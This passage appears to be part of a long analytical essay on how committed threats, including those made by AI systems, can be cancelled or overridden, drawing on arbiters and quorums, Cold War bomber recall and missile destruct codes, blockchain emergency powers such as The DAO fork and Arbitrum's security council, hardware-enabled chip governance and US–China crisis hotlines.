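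*Optimal Dynamic Mediation* (Fanning, 2023) finds that even the best mediator who can't impose outcomes must at first delay agreements that involve committed players, so that flexible players have a reason to admit that they are flexible. An AI system with minutes to respond could not wait that long. The paper also finds that a designer who can impose outcomes, including disagreement when both sides claim to be committed, does much better and in some cases eliminates all waste.

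Ekmekci and Zhang add to Abreu and Gul's model a court that can see whether a party's claim is justified. A justified player threatens to go to court whenever it gets the chance, and an unjustified player sometimes bluffs with the same ultimatum. If fighting an ultimatum costs the defender 30% of the amount in dispute, and the court never sides with an unjustified challenger, then 30% of ultimatums are bluffs for as long as bluffing continues. If the share were lower, defenders would always yield and bluffing would become more attractive, and if it were higher, they would always fight.

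Access to the court can hurt the player who has it, because not using it suggests a weak claim. Ekmekci and Zhang find that access never helps an unjustified challenger when justified claims are very rare. When such claims are less rare, access can help if the challenger's initial reputation is neither too high nor too low.

A right of appeal against a committed response would invite similar bluffs. Suppose an arbiter cancels the response in 90% of false alarms and 5% of violations. An appeal is worth 36 to an innocent party and 2 to a violator, so a fee between these figures would discourage violators who had to pay it alone. But the committed side would also gain from a wrongful cancellation and might help to pay. Their combined expected gain from a violator's appeal is 0.05 × 70 = 3.5, so the fee has to be higher than 3.5.

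### What an arbiter has to see, and what it has to ignore

The arbiter must see both sides' records and the committed side's sensor data. It should not care about the 70 that a response would destroy. A humane arbiter who weighed that loss would cancel every time, since the response cannot undo the violation. Fanning cites a finding by Kydd (2001) that mediators who only want to avoid war are ineffective, while biased ones can help. For a related reason, an arbiter whose main aim is peace is a poor choice to hold the power to cancel a threat.

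The arbiter should also ignore how rare violations are, though this is less obvious. Suppose the threat works so well that violations occur in only 0.1% of periods, while false alarms still occur in 2%. About 95% of alarms are then false. Now suppose the arbiter finds evidence that appears after 90% of violations and only 5% of false alarms. The chance that this was a violation is still only about 47%, so an arbiter who cancels whenever innocence is more likely than guilt would cancel. Violators would notice, and the threat would stop deterring them because its earlier success had made violations rare.

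The arbiter should therefore apply a fixed test to the evidence, such as upholding the response whenever a named record confirms a crossing. With the evidence above, this rule would uphold the response after 90% of violations and wrongly uphold it after 5% of false alarms. The arbiter would have to let a response go ahead even though it is more likely than not to hit an innocent party. Many people would refuse to do that if the response could kill, so an arbiter's promise to follow the test in such cases may be a bluff.

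### Capture, delay and refusal

After a trigger, both parties want the threat cancelled even when it shouldn't be, so neither will hold an arbiter to the rules. In an ordinary dispute, letting the parties choose the arbiter together gives some balance, because each vetoes candidates who favour the other. Here, both would choose the most lenient candidate available. The arbiter therefore has to be appointed before any alarm, and an outside body should control dismissal as well.

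The two sides could also offer the arbiter a bribe of up to 70. A bribe works like the destroyed fee, because neither side gets the money back. If the smallest bribe the arbiter would accept is above 40, a violator loses by crossing however the two sides split the bribe, and if it is above 70, they won't pay it. One way to raise that minimum is to make the arbiter post a bond and forfeit it if a later inquiry finds a wrongful release. If inquiries catch half of such releases, the bond has to be above 140 to raise the minimum above 70. A corrupt arbiter could also demand up to 40 from an innocent party for the release it is due. Drawing the arbiter at random from a panel when the alarm sounds would make both bribery and extortion harder to arrange.

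The system needs a default for when the arbiter decides too late, just as it does for late evidence. Suppose the arbiter in the earlier example decides in time in 80% of cases. If the system responds by default, it stops 72% of mistaken responses and releases 4% of violations. If it cancels by default, it stops 92% of mistaken responses and releases 24% of violations. In the standing example, 24% is well below the limit of about 75%, so cancelling looks better. But this assumes that delays happen by chance, and a violator might cause one by flooding the arbiter with documents or cutting its communications.

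A cautious arbiter may also avoid deciding and let the default take effect. People will blame the arbiter by name if it cancels the response to a real violation, but they will put much of the blame for a response to a false alarm on the machine. If the default is to respond and the arbiter rules on only half of all cases, the share of false alarms in which it cancels the response falls from 90% to 45%. The rules could require a signed decision either way, with published reasons, and pass the case to a deputy if the arbiter hasn't decided by a set time. Allowing time for a deputy uses up part of the deadline, so this suits disputes that allow hours better than those that allow minutes.

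### How many signatures?

A quorum spreads the decision over several people, so that the system doesn't depend on one person's honesty or availability. Dual-key weapons and multi-signature contracts work the same way. Suppose five neutral signers judge an alarm independently, and each signs the cancellation in time after 80% of false alarms but is also fooled into signing after 40% of well-disguised violations.

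| Signatures needed to cancel | False alarms released | Violations released | Does the threat deter? | Mistaken responses per 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 92% | No | 0.01 |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 66% | Yes | 0.1 |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 32% | Yes | 1.2 |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 9% | Yes | 5.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 1% | Yes | 13.4 |

Requiring all five signatures would prevent only a third of mistaken responses. Requiring two looks best in the table but leaves little room for error, because the threat fails if violators can fool each signer slightly more than 45% of the time. With three, it fails only at about 64%, so three is probably safer when nobody knows how good the disguises will be.

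The quorum also determines how many signers an attacker has to reach. If cancelling takes three of five signatures, a violator must corrupt three signers to escape, and a forger who wants the response to go ahead must block three. If it takes two, the violator needs two and the forger needs four. If three signers each demand more than about 13.5 for a false signature, the total bribe is above 40, which is enough to preserve the threat.

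As with paired sensors, the figures are too optimistic if one cause, such as a forged log, can mislead all the signers. Five copies of the same AI model would therefore be a poor quorum.

Giving the parties seats also weakens a quorum. If the committed side and the other side each hold one of the five seats, both will sign after every trigger, so a rule of three signatures needs only one of the three outsiders. After a disguised violation, at least one outsider signs with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, which is enough to make the threat fail. A rule of four signatures needs two of the three outsiders. It cancels the threat after about 35% of disguised violations and 90% of false alarms, so the threat still works even when the parties hold seats.

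## How have recall and override systems worked in practice?

Recall and override systems differ in what happens if nobody acts. Some bomber crews must turn home unless they get a further order, while a missile with a remote self-destruct command keeps flying unless somebody sends the command.

The default matters when messages get lost. If 5% are lost and the response needs a confirmation, 5% of violators escape. That hardly matters in the standing example, where responding to about one violation in four is enough to deter. If the response instead continues unless somebody cancels it, 5% of cancellations fail. As with late evidence, an attacker can exploit either default, here by blocking messages.

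If the system stops by default, the threat also becomes a bluff again, unless whoever must confirm the response has their own reason to confirm it.

### Bombers that turned back

The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958) describes a US Air Force procedure called "Fail Safe". Bombers would take off on warning of an attack and fly towards their targets. At a set point on the route, each crew would turn home unless it had received a "go" word. In tests, the word reached 95% of the aircraft. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the turning point varied with every mission, and a crew that received an order to proceed had to check it with its base and in several other ways.

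The Air Force chief worried that poor early warning and slow decisions could leave the bombers on the ground when Soviet weapons arrived. Fail Safe let commanders launch the bombers on doubtful evidence and decide later whether to attack, which protected the ability to retaliate without committing anyone to do so.

An enemy could have sent the bombers home by jamming the radio so that the "go" order didn't reach them. In the standing example, losing 5% of the aircraft this way reduces the damage from 40 to 38 if each does equal damage. The enemy would have to keep the order from about three quarters of them before it gained by crossing the line. A forged order would have been far more dangerous than a lost one, so crews had to authenticate the order.

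Keeping armed bombers in the air also caused accidents. In January 1966, an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker near Palomares, Spain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* reports that more than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the cleanup and that some may have been seriously exposed to plutonium.

### Keys that start a missile

The Air Force chief warned in the same memorandum that nobody could recall a missile launched on a false alarm. Governments therefore designed nearly all their controls to work before launch.

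Permissive action links are electronic locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until somebody enters a closely held code. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, notes that the United States fitted them to its weapons overseas only in the 1960s, after its arsenal had grown to 20,000. In 1990, thousands of weapons on naval vessels still had none. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together, so that a rogue officer can't launch a weapon alone.

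These controls authenticate an order, but they don't test the reasons for it. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes how a command centre in the American system adds authentication and unlock codes to the president's order and sends it directly to the crews. A president who believes a false alarm can give an order that passes every check. Blair writes that the system's designers wanted to enable nuclear use quickly, not to block it.

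Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles between 1959 and 1963. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its key, but neither could stop a missile in flight.

| What the keyholder does | If the key is needed to start | If the key can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the key | The response can begin | The response ends |
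| Refuses to turn it | No response | The response goes ahead |
| Dies or loses contact | No response | The response goes ahead |

If a response requires two keys, an adversary has to consider whether both holders would turn them. If each holder would do so after 80% of violations, and they decide independently, 64% of violations lead to a response. If each would do so after only half of violations, the share falls to 25%, just below the level required in the standing example.

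An attack that kills everyone who can authorize retaliation also prevents it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case and put it into service in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it. By his account, leaders could activate Perimeter in a crisis. If officers in a deep bunker then lost contact with the high command and sensors detected nuclear explosions, the officers could launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Yarynich said the officers made the final decision, although journalists often describe Perimeter as a fully automatic "dead hand". Outsiders can't verify his account or tell how Russia has changed the system since.

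Yarynich also said Perimeter let leaders wait during a doubtful alarm, because they knew retaliation would still be possible if they died. If so, a firmer commitment to retaliate made mistaken retaliation less likely. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could hardly deter the United States.

### A missile that could be destroyed in flight

Frankel, a physicist, proposed a way to stop a missile after launch. Test missiles already carried explosives that a safety officer could set off remotely, but operational nuclear missiles did not. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any nuclear weapon launched by accident. Frankel searched American archives and asked former officials, but found no official study of how to disable or destroy such a weapon.

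In his design, sensors would report every launch to a control centre. If a launch was unauthorised, whoever had the authority to order launches could have the missile destroyed, and satellites would relay a coded signal to the warhead. He calculated that a satellite would need a transmitter of no more than 12 watts. The launching country would also notify the target, which might otherwise retaliate.

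Notification alone might not be enough, because the target country had to believe the danger was over. Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheapest, but the target would still see the warhead coming. If a conventional explosive were used instead, the launching country might stage an explosion that left the warhead intact. Frankel suggested setting off a very small nuclear explosion in space, because both countries could detect its X-rays.

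The main objection was that an enemy might obtain the codes and use them to cancel the response to its own violation. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* recounts that Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and long-range missiles, refused to fit destruct mechanisms to operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to blow them all up in flight. General Thomas Power, who headed the command, feared that even the existence of such a mechanism would let enemy agents disable the weapons.

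Frankel replied that an enemy could hardly guess a code. Each code would be a random 32-bit number, with about four billion possibilities, and the missile would accept only a few attempts. Even 100 attempts would have about a one in 43 million chance of success. He proposed guarding against spies by storing codes for different missiles at different centres, or by splitting each code so that no one centre held all of it. In the running example, an enemy that stole the codes for a fifth of the missiles would reduce the damage from 40 to 32, still far more than the 10 it would gain by crossing the line.

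He also proposed a "disable code" that would permanently switch off the missile's destruct receiver. Leaders would send it once they had irrevocably decided to attack, after which stolen destruct codes would be useless.

This works for a deliberate attack, but not when leaders launch on a warning and want to be able to destroy their missiles if the warning proves false. In that case they can't send the disable code, so stolen destruct codes would still work. Yet Frankel saw one of the system's main benefits in this case. Leaders would have about 20 more minutes to judge whether the warning was real, so they could launch with less fear of a mistake, and an enemy would find a threat to launch on warning more credible.

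Launching would also be a weaker commitment if leaders could cancel it. Frankel acknowledged the worry that a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles and then destroying them if the other side didn't back down. He thought 40 years of nuclear history made this unrealistic, but no president in those years had missiles he could destroy on command. The other side might also retaliate before learning whether the launch was a bluff.

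No nuclear power is publicly known to have fitted such a system to its operational missiles. Frankel found that retired submarine commanders were firmly opposed to permissive action links and uncomfortable with destruct codes, because both would make the weapons more complicated and less reliable. If forced to choose, they somewhat preferred destruct codes, which would not stop a commander from launching.

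### The code that people overruled

Smart contracts continue by default, so even if a court declares an agreement void, the program will still move the money. In *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2016) propose standards for ending one. They say a termination mechanism should halt the code and work only for whoever has the right to use it, which could be one party, all parties jointly or a court. It should also enforce any conditions, such as a termination fee, and automatically compensate anyone who has already performed part of the contract.

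They show how to build such exits on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. A contract can include a command that deletes it or a switch that disables its functions. It can also read some of its terms from a second contract, which an authorised party can replace. For a committed threat, a replaceable term could be as dangerous as a cancel command, because an owner able to change the size of the response can reduce it to nothing.

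The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, had no switch for turning off a faulty function. In June 2016, an attacker found a flaw in the function for splitting the fund and called it repeatedly, collecting ether, Ethereum's currency, each time. Marino reported in Hacking Distributed (2016) that the exploit already involved $53 million, and argued that such a switch could have stopped the theft soon after somebody noticed it.

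A delay in The DAO's code helped save the investors. Buterin (2016), a co-founder of Ethereum, told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* on 17 June that the attacker could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days. He presented a plan to freeze it in the meantime. Developers then prepared a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's rules that would take the ether back. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that the Ethereum Foundation could not decide alone whether to fork and that "no decision is the right one".

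According to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*, 87% of the vote among ether holders favoured the fork. On 20 July, the fork moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could recover their money. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that about 85% of miners, who run the computers that add transactions to the blockchain, had adopted it.

The fork's opponents kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether. In their declaration, they objected that Ethereum had promised programs that would run exactly as written, without interference (Ethereum Classic, 2016). They also argued that a unit of ether should be worth the same whoever holds it, and that the vote was unrepresentative because its organisers had first called it unofficial and then relied on it. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Todd (2016) also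 opposed the fork, but wanted the community to have genuine control if it went ahead. Fortune (2016) reported that Ethereum's developers had lobbied for the fork, and that critics complained that some influential supporters had invested in The DAO.

The DAO fork shows that a program without a cancel command can still have an override, because the people who run the network's computers can change the rules. An AI system's commitment through a smart contract therefore holds only as long as those people are unwilling to intervene. The DAO attacker stood to lose from the fork, whereas both sides would want the network to stop a committed threat once it had been triggered.

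### Pause keys and security councils

Many blockchain projects now build in an override from the start. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) examined 601 technical exploits in which an emergency power could in theory have helped. Somebody used one in 130 of them. They also compared different kinds of keyholder across 52 well-documented interventions.

| Who can intervene | Typical time to contain the attack | Cases | Average containment success |
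|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of keyholders | About 30 minutes | 38 | 38% |
| A council or committee with delegated powers | 60 to 90 minutes | 9 | 54% |
| A vote or other community process | Days to weeks | 5 | 88% |

The slowest method's apparent advantage is misleading. Elem and Talmon caution that the last row contains just five cases, most of which involved recovering money that somebody had already frozen or negotiated over. Half an hour would also be too slow for many attacks, since some finish within a single transaction. The DAO's investors recovered their money through a slow community process only because the code delayed the withdrawal. For a committed AI system, a delay before it responds may therefore matter more than a keyholder who can act quickly.

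A pause key can also expire too soon. Balancer, a trading system, gave its team the power to pause each pool of money, but made that power expire after a fixed period so that the code would eventually be final. When attackers exploited a flaw in November 2025, the power had expired for the older pools and nobody could pause them, but the team paused newer ones and contained the loss there. Elem and Talmon recommend letting such powers expire only after the code has passed specified security tests. But if the designer of a committed threat follows this advice, an adversary may doubt the threat until the power expires.

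Overrides can also block some actions but miss others. During the same attack, the blockchain company Sonic Labs froze the suspected attacker's accounts within two hours. This blocked direct transfers, but the attacker used signed permissions to move money through an account that wasn't frozen, and 78.5% of the funds were lost. Cancelling one command in an AI system might likewise fail if the system had already given another agent permission to respond.

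Emergency powers can be used for other purposes. Elem and Talmon describe how Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company in January 2026. After the Balancer attack, by contrast, the emergency keyholders of StakeWise, another blockchain project, used their power to recover $20.7 million, and the team then started a vote to give that power up.

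### What Arbitrum's users learned

Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has a security council of 12 elected members who can change its core contracts in an emergency if nine agree. In April 2026, thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, another blockchain project, and left some of it on Arbitrum. The council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million.

The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (21 April 2026) explains that the council temporarily added a function that let it act as though it owned an account. It used the function to move the thieves' ether to a frozen address, then restored the original contract. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that members debated for hours and consulted law enforcement. Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that developed Arbitrum, told Coin-Turk (*Arbitrum’da 30.000 ETH’lik ani müdahale*) that the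 council could not consult all token holders because this would have warned the thieves.

Users disagreed about the freeze. On the Arbitrum forum, one said everybody already knew about the council and thanked it for rescuing people's funds. Another supported the freeze but pointed out that the council could use the same method to impersonate any address, and asked what would stop it from using the method for something else. Several users wanted published rules for future emergencies. Others on social media thought a network that could freeze money this way should not be called decentralised.

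These reactions don't measure how many users stopped believing that Arbitrum's code was final. Elem and Talmon used software to rate the tone of 271 posts about interventions on several networks, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.028, almost neutral, but someone can welcome a rescue and still trust the code less. At a minimum, the freeze showed anyone relying on a commitment made through Arbitrum that nine people could undo it.

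On 1 May, a US court order restricted Arbitrum from moving the frozen ether, because people with earlier court judgments against North Korea wanted it as compensation. LayerZero, the company whose technology the thieves had exploited, had blamed North Korea for the theft. Token holders voted by about 91% to release the ether to a fund for Kelp DAO's losses, but The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that the order might block the transfer. Whoever can cancel an AI system's threat may face similar pressure from courts or governments with their own aims.

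The council's powers also have routine uses. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) of 24 May reports that the council repaired a flaw in Arbitrum's voting system about 66 hours after the foundation notified it, with no money at risk. Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026) reports that in November the council recovered another $30 million linked to a hack of the Binance exchange. By then, users could no longer dismiss intervention as a one-time event. In December, CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that enough token holders had voted on releasing those funds for the vote to be valid.

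### Chips that several countries control

AI hardware could enforce a rule that no single owner can change. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), part of work commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, proposes attaching a secure processor to an AI chip to check the chip's activity against a set of rules. An enclosure would protect both from tampering. For example, the rules could prevent the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

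*Flexible* means that the parties can update the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that accept new rules or firmware (the chip's built-in software) only if all the parties to an agreement, or a large fraction of them, have cryptographically signed the update. Otherwise the old rules stay in force. A country falling behind in AI would then keep some say over how others used the technology, and might feel less pressure to use its military advantage while it still had one.

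Parts of this system already exist, since some chips on sale accept only signed firmware and can attest to what they are running. The complete system was a proposal in 2025. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both new chip designs and ways to retrofit existing hardware.

The proposal concerns agreements about AI development, but requiring the same signatures could also prevent the owner of a committed threat from changing it alone. Requiring every country's signature would block some necessary corrections, while requiring fewer would let most of the countries rewrite the rules over the others' objections. Even if every government agreed, collecting their signatures could take longer than an AI system waits before responding.

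A chip can also enforce only what it can check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that some rules, especially those against malicious use, may be hard to turn into automatic tests. An escape clause for accidents has the same difficulty, because a chip can measure how much computation a program uses but can't detect whether a violation was intentional.

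## What have crisis hotlines achieved, and what is planned for AI incidents?

A chip can't detect an adversary's intent, but the adversary's government can explain it if it can quickly reach the committed side. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for such messages in 1963, and the United States and China have set up several since 1998. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to add one for AI incidents.

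### From letters to a teleprinter

In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev negotiated by letter. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which first suggested a settlement, took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full because embassy staff in Moscow had to translate, encode and cable it in sections. A second letter with harder terms followed before Kennedy had answered the first. The Soviet government broadcast the second letter by radio, which was faster than a cable but made the terms public and harder to withdraw.

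The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) made each responsible for keeping the link working on its own territory and for promptly delivering messages to its head of government. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". FAS's *Hotline* records that the United States wanted to reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

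The hotline carried text between teleprinters, although films show it as a red telephone. The president would telephone a message to the Pentagon, where operators typed, encrypted and transmitted it, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2024). Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, point out that text spared leaders from relying on live translation. It also gave them time to read a message carefully before replying.

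### What the messages did in 1967 and 1973

For four years the governments used the link only for New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. On 5 June 1967, hours after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin sent a message that took 12 minutes to reach the Pentagon. Only then did American defence secretary Robert McNamara learn that the terminal was in the Pentagon, and he had the line extended to the White House.

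The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes this as the first substantive message on the hotline, and records that the American secretary of state had written to his Soviet counterpart more than two hours earlier. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson promised to use American influence to end the fighting and welcomed Kosygin's promise to do the same. Each leader learned from the exchange that the other wanted a ceasefire, but the exchange is weak evidence that the hotline averted a wider war, because both governments had already decided to seek a ceasefire.

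Three days later, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet or Egyptian forces might have mistaken them for an attack. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* records that American diplomats telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington at 10:15 and 11 a.m. President Lyndon Johnson also told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and asked him to tell the others concerned. By 12:45 p.m., Kosygin had acknowledged the message and said he had passed it to President Nasser of Egypt, according to documents in the same library.

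This is the best-documented success of the hotline in that war. Although Egypt had broken off relations with the United States two days earlier, the warning reached its president within about two and a half hours of the first telephone call. Whether it prevented a clash is much less certain. Neither Moscow nor Cairo is known to have been preparing to act against the aircraft, and the Soviet embassy also received the news by telephone.

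The hotline also carried threats. On 10 June, as Israeli forces advanced into Syria, Kosygin warned Johnson that the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Johnson pressed Israel to accept a ceasefire and moved American warships closer to Syria. Officials present later recalled that he expected Soviet ships to notice the movement and report it to Moscow. The fighting ended that day. Kosygin's message probably added to the pressure on Israel, but it also led the United States to move forces towards a possible confrontation.

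In the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to complain to President Richard Nixon that Israel had broken a ceasefire. But the most dangerous message of the crisis was a letter that the Soviet ambassador read out over the telephone on 24 October, in which Brezhnev said that he might send troops to the region alone if the United States would not join him. American forces went on heightened alert around the world that night. Sending the letter over the hotline, which was a teleprinter link, would hardly have made it less alarming, because the Americans had understood the threat.

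The Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) reprints an official history that credits the Washington–Moscow hotline with preventing possible misunderstanding of American fleet movements in 1967. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, call such channels critical to preventing escalation in the Cold War. They report that the two governments used the hotline dozens of times, and they quote an American defence secretary who in 1983 called it "invaluable in major crises". The claim that the hotline prevented misunderstanding is better supported than the claim that it prevented war, because leaders who send a reassuring message already want to avoid war and might have found another way to say so.

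### Agreed rules for accidents

The 1963 memorandum did not specify when either government had to send a message, but an agreement of September 1971 did so for nuclear accidents. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. Both governments had to give advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other country. They would mainly use the hotline for urgent messages.

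The duty to report unidentified objects is especially useful against false alarms because it applies to the side that has the alarm. A government that sees a possible attack has to tell the supposed attacker, who can then explain what was seen. But the agreement doesn't require the first government to believe the explanation or to hold its fire.

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened the next year. Their staff exchange routine notices, such as announcements of missile tests, around the clock and leave the hotline free for heads of government. This daily work keeps the staff in practice and the equipment in working order, whereas the hotline had gone almost unused for four years when Kosygin's first message arrived.

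The centres were still in use long after the Soviet Union collapsed. In November 2024, Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia had sent the United States an automatic warning through its centre 30 minutes before the launch. Such a notice can keep warning officers from mistaking the missile for an attack on their own country. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether the officers would have made that mistake without the notice.

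### Calls that Beijing did not take

American officials hoped for a similar record with China. The two countries announced a link between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008. Freeman and McFarland describe what happened when the United States tried to contact China during a crisis.

| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
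| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2020 | China feared that President Trump would start a crisis before the American election | The top American general reassured his Chinese counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022 | The speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan | The American defence secretary and the top general could not reach their counterparts |
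| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused the call |

Before the successful call of 2020, unofficial contacts had told the Pentagon what worried China, so American officials knew which fear to address. China was willing to listen because it thought an attack might be imminent. In 2023, by contrast, China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talks. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* infers that China ignores calls when it sees no immediate danger of escalation.

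If so, the unanswered calls are less worrying than they look. None of the crises in the table led to fighting. But the inference is based on a handful of cases, and only the 2020 call is evidence of the line working when China was afraid. There is little experience of routine use either, as Stokes and Cooper cite a count of four uses of the defence link between 2008 and 2014.

### Seatbelts for speeders

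Chinese experts object that hotlines make American forces bolder, a view Freeman and McFarland summarise as "seatbelts for speeders". If an American pilot knows that a call between ministers can calm tensions after a collision, he may fly closer to the Chinese coast. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone or something else will limit the consequences.

The standing example shows a case where the objection is right. Suppose patrolling near the line is worth 1 per period to the other side and carries a 5% risk of an accidental crossing, from which it gains nothing. Without a hotline, it would lose an average of 0.05 × 40 = 2 per period from the response, so it stays away. If a hotline stops 80% of responses to accidents, the average loss falls to 0.4 and it patrols. The committed side now responds to an accident in 1% of periods, whereas without the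 hotline it never did because there were no patrols.

If the patrols are worth 3, the other side sends them with or without a hotline, and the hotline reduces responses to accidents from 5% of periods to 1%. The hotline does harm only when patrols are worth between 0.4 and 2, because the other side would not send them without it. If patrols are worth 1, charging the other side slightly more than 15 for each excused crossing would make them unprofitable again.

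Stokes and Cooper trace the argument to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", a threat to enter a confrontation that neither side fully controls. A hotline makes such a confrontation easier to control, so it weakens the threat and may encourage the other side to risk a crisis. Stokes and Cooper also warn that confidence in American restraint could encourage Chinese forces to take more risks short of open war. China has also avoided crisis agreements with most of its weaker neighbours, perhaps because the risk of escalation frightens them more than it frightens China.

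The objection is sound in theory, but neither side of this dispute has measured whether patrols became riskier after a hotline opened, so the size of the effect is unknown. The United States also had its own reasons to patrol near China before any hotline existed.

Stokes and Cooper want Washington to favour channels that restrain Beijing, and to include other countries so that China cannot bully weaker rivals. Freeman and McFarland recommend continuing to negotiate hotlines, because the talks help repair relations after a crisis, but not relying on China to answer during a crisis. They also suggest regular low-profile meetings between officials and more unofficial contacts, which Beijing may be less likely to suspend.

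### Who is allowed to answer?

The structure of China's government may also explain its silence. Freeman and McFarland write that information flows mainly downwards, and that a junior official who spoke directly to a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence. Officials don't want to answer until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. *China Brief* noted in 2024 that even the defence minister had no real power to decide and did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces.

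The procedure is slow even when China cooperates. Officials receive a notice, agree to talk, schedule the call and then hold it, and the rules allow them 48 hours to respond. The exception is China's border with India, where battalion and brigade commanders can call each other immediately.

The border hotlines suggest that Chinese leaders can delegate when they think a quick answer serves them, which supports the view that their silence towards Washington is at least partly deliberate. But a local commander can explain where his patrol is standing without deciding how China should respond to the bombing of an embassy. Both explanations are probably partly true, and they lead to different remedies. Better equipment won't persuade a government that wants to stay silent, but it may help one whose officials are afraid to speak.

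Freeman and McFarland support a proposal by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a text channel on which a duty officer could confirm that a message had arrived while the leaders decided on a formal reply. The officer would not have to talk to a foreigner. Kosygin's acknowledgement of the message about the Liberty in 1967 went further than a receipt, because he also said that he had told Nasser. Ruhl also argues that a text-only channel would be easier to protect against damage in a war.

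### The channel for AI incidents

Official talks on AI between Washington and Beijing stopped after a meeting in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue in May 2026. At their September summit they added a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House wrote "SI" (super intelligence), Trump's preferred name for AI.

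At the summit, the two governments also promised to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A response by a military AI system might fall under either arrangement, and neither government has explained how the two relate.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, said in a speech on 10 November that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the channel would carry alerts about serious incidents, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that each government would notify the other of incidents involving its own models. A week after the speech, neither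 government had said publicly what would count as a serious incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents answered more of these questions.

| Question | Nuclear accidents, 1971 | AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be reported? | Incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on warning systems, and interference with those systems | A "serious incident", with no public definition |
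| Who has to report it? | Either government, including one that sees a possible attack | The government whose models are involved, by Bessent's account |
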